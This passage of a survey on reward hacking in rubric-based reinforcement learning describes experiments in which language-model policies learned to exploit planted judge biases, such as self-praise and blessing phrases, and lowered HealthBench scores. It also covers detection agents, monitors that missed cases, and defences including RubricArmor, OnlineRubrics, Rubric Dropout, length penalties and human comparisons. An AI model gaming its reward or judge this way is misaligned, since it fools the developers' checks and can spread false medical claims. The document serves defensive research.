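Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked with rubrics and planted the flaw in the judge instead. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds two scores:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has a chosen feature, otherwise 0).

The feature was certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular layout. Because the researchers knew both parts of the reward, they could see when the policy began to get more of the bonus while scoring lower on the rubric.

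The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical prompts with each of the four features, for eight runs in total. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers suspect that in the other two it produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it, which would fit the idea of exposure.

How soon the policy exploited a feature was related to how strongly that feature was associated with successful answers early in training. The researchers measured this association with an *odds ratio*, the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Features with ratios around 1 took hold between steps 68 and 116. A feature that accompanies good answers becomes more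 common as training reinforces those answers, which makes it hard to recognise as a shortcut. Six runs are too few to establish that the odds ratio generally predicts the timing.

The damage varied as well. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, while training with a bonus for blessings raised it only to 43.2. On Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, the scores of some affected policies barely dropped, so a developer who relied on that test could have missed the problem.

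Wang and colleagues also built an agent that uses training logs to find when exploitation starts. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the step at which it spread. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. Each of these runs contained one large, planted bias, whereas a real judge has many smaller, overlapping ones.

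### Stronger judges and criteria for faults

Defenders of rubric rewards accept that policies exploit judges, but argue that the weak judge in these experiments was a cheap, old model and that a better one removes most of the problem. The comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues supports this claim for errors made by the judge itself. A better judge costs more, though. At the prices in *Rubric Dropout*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Combining several judges can reduce the effect of each judge's biases, but neither a stronger judge nor a group of judges can supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

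The obvious remedy for missing penalties is to write more criteria for faults. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, try to find the missing ones before training starts:

1. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion in the rubric and yet be bad.
2. The judge grades it. If it gets full marks, another model call checks whether the supposed defect is real and serious.
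3. If so, a model revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.
4. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

In one of their examples, a rubric checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the revised rubric adds a criterion about the city's location. For the ibuprofen question, the attacking model might put the warning after a page on the drug's history. The revised rubric could then require the warning to come first.

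Over nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Writing sample answers without trying to fool the rubric gave 72.8%, so much of the gain came from deliberately trying to fool it. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons.

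Seven attacks are few compared with the thousands of answers a policy tries in training. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also both the attacker and the model that confirmed the defects. If it classified the claim that food makes ibuprofen safe as true, it would never report that claim as a defect, and the rubric would go into training without a criterion covering it.

### Rubrics that change during training

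A rubric written before training can't cover everything a policy will learn to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, OnlineRubrics, that adds criteria during training. It pairs answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier one, either the initial policy or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini reads eight pairs for each prompt and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight weighted criteria, and the judge grades the new answers on the longer rubric before the policy is updated.

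A short proof supports the idea. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing ones. The proof doesn't show that o3-mini finds the right criteria, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with human-written rubrics:

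| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With universal criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

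(The GPQA-Diamond results come from policies trained on expert questions in science and mathematics, and the others from policies trained on general questions.)

OnlineRubrics did better than fixed rubrics on every test. Drawing criteria from a comparison of two answers also worked better than drawing them from one answer, and better than adding the same universal criteria to every prompt. Some of the new criteria were clearly aimed at preventing exploitation, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration". But language models assigned the scores on every test except GPQA-Diamond, where the lead of about two points amounts to about four questions. A model also decides which differences count as improvements. If o3-mini favors confident, thorough-looking answers, as the judge does, it may write a criterion that rewards a new trick.

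*Rubric Dropout* uses fewer resources to change the rubric. At each step it leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria for a prompt, using the same selection for every answer in the group so that the rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one vague criterion then earns no reward on steps that omit that criterion. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, leaving out half the criteria raised the reference judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

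Randomly dropping criteria slowed the decline in the reference score but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Near-duplicates weaken the method, because if three criteria cover much the same thing, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together worked better. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

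Dropout could be risky for a short rubric with a single fault. Whenever it omitted C5 from the ibuprofen rubric, answer C would rise to second place, above the sound answer B, and the update would reinforce the false claim. Yang and colleagues tested longer rubrics. A developer could reduce the risk by exempting safety criteria from dropout.

### Penalties for length

The two AlpacaEval columns show how much of the apparent improvement comes from longer answers. Fixed rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by more than 16 points but did not raise the length-adjusted rate. OnlineRubrics raised the ordinary rate by about 25 points and the adjusted rate by only 2 or 3. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew more under the weak judge (4.1 times as long in medicine) than under the strong one (2.8 times), so length is also a warning sign that is easy to check.

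A direct length penalty can remove much of the padding, as Liu and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini, but it can't distinguish padding from substance. If the penalty is 0.01 per word, a 20-word list of warning signs reduces the reward by 0.2, slightly more than the 3/16 it adds through C2, and the policy will learn to leave the list out. The sentence about food is short, so the penalty would barely reduce its reward. A length penalty is a reasonable addition to a rubric, but it does little about factual errors.

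### Returning to people

All these defences use models to judge which answers are good. The best reply to the critics' objection is to have people regularly compare answers from the current policy and an earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which. This tests the judge on the answers that training has selected.

Large failures would take few comparisons to detect. If people preferred the untrained medical model as often as the panel did, on 78% of prompts, 30 comparisons would give a statistically significant result about nine times in ten. Slower declines require more comparisons. If people prefer the older policy 60% of the time, 100 comparisons will detect the decline about half the time, and 400 will almost always detect it.

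The prompts need to be new each time, as with any held-out test. A preference for the older policy doesn't show which criterion or which habit of the judge caused the decline, so someone still has to read the answers to find out. The choice of readers matters as much as it did before training. A pharmacist would probably notice the false claim about food, but readers without medical knowledge might prefer the longer, more confident answer that includes it, and the developer would take their preference as a reason to continue.
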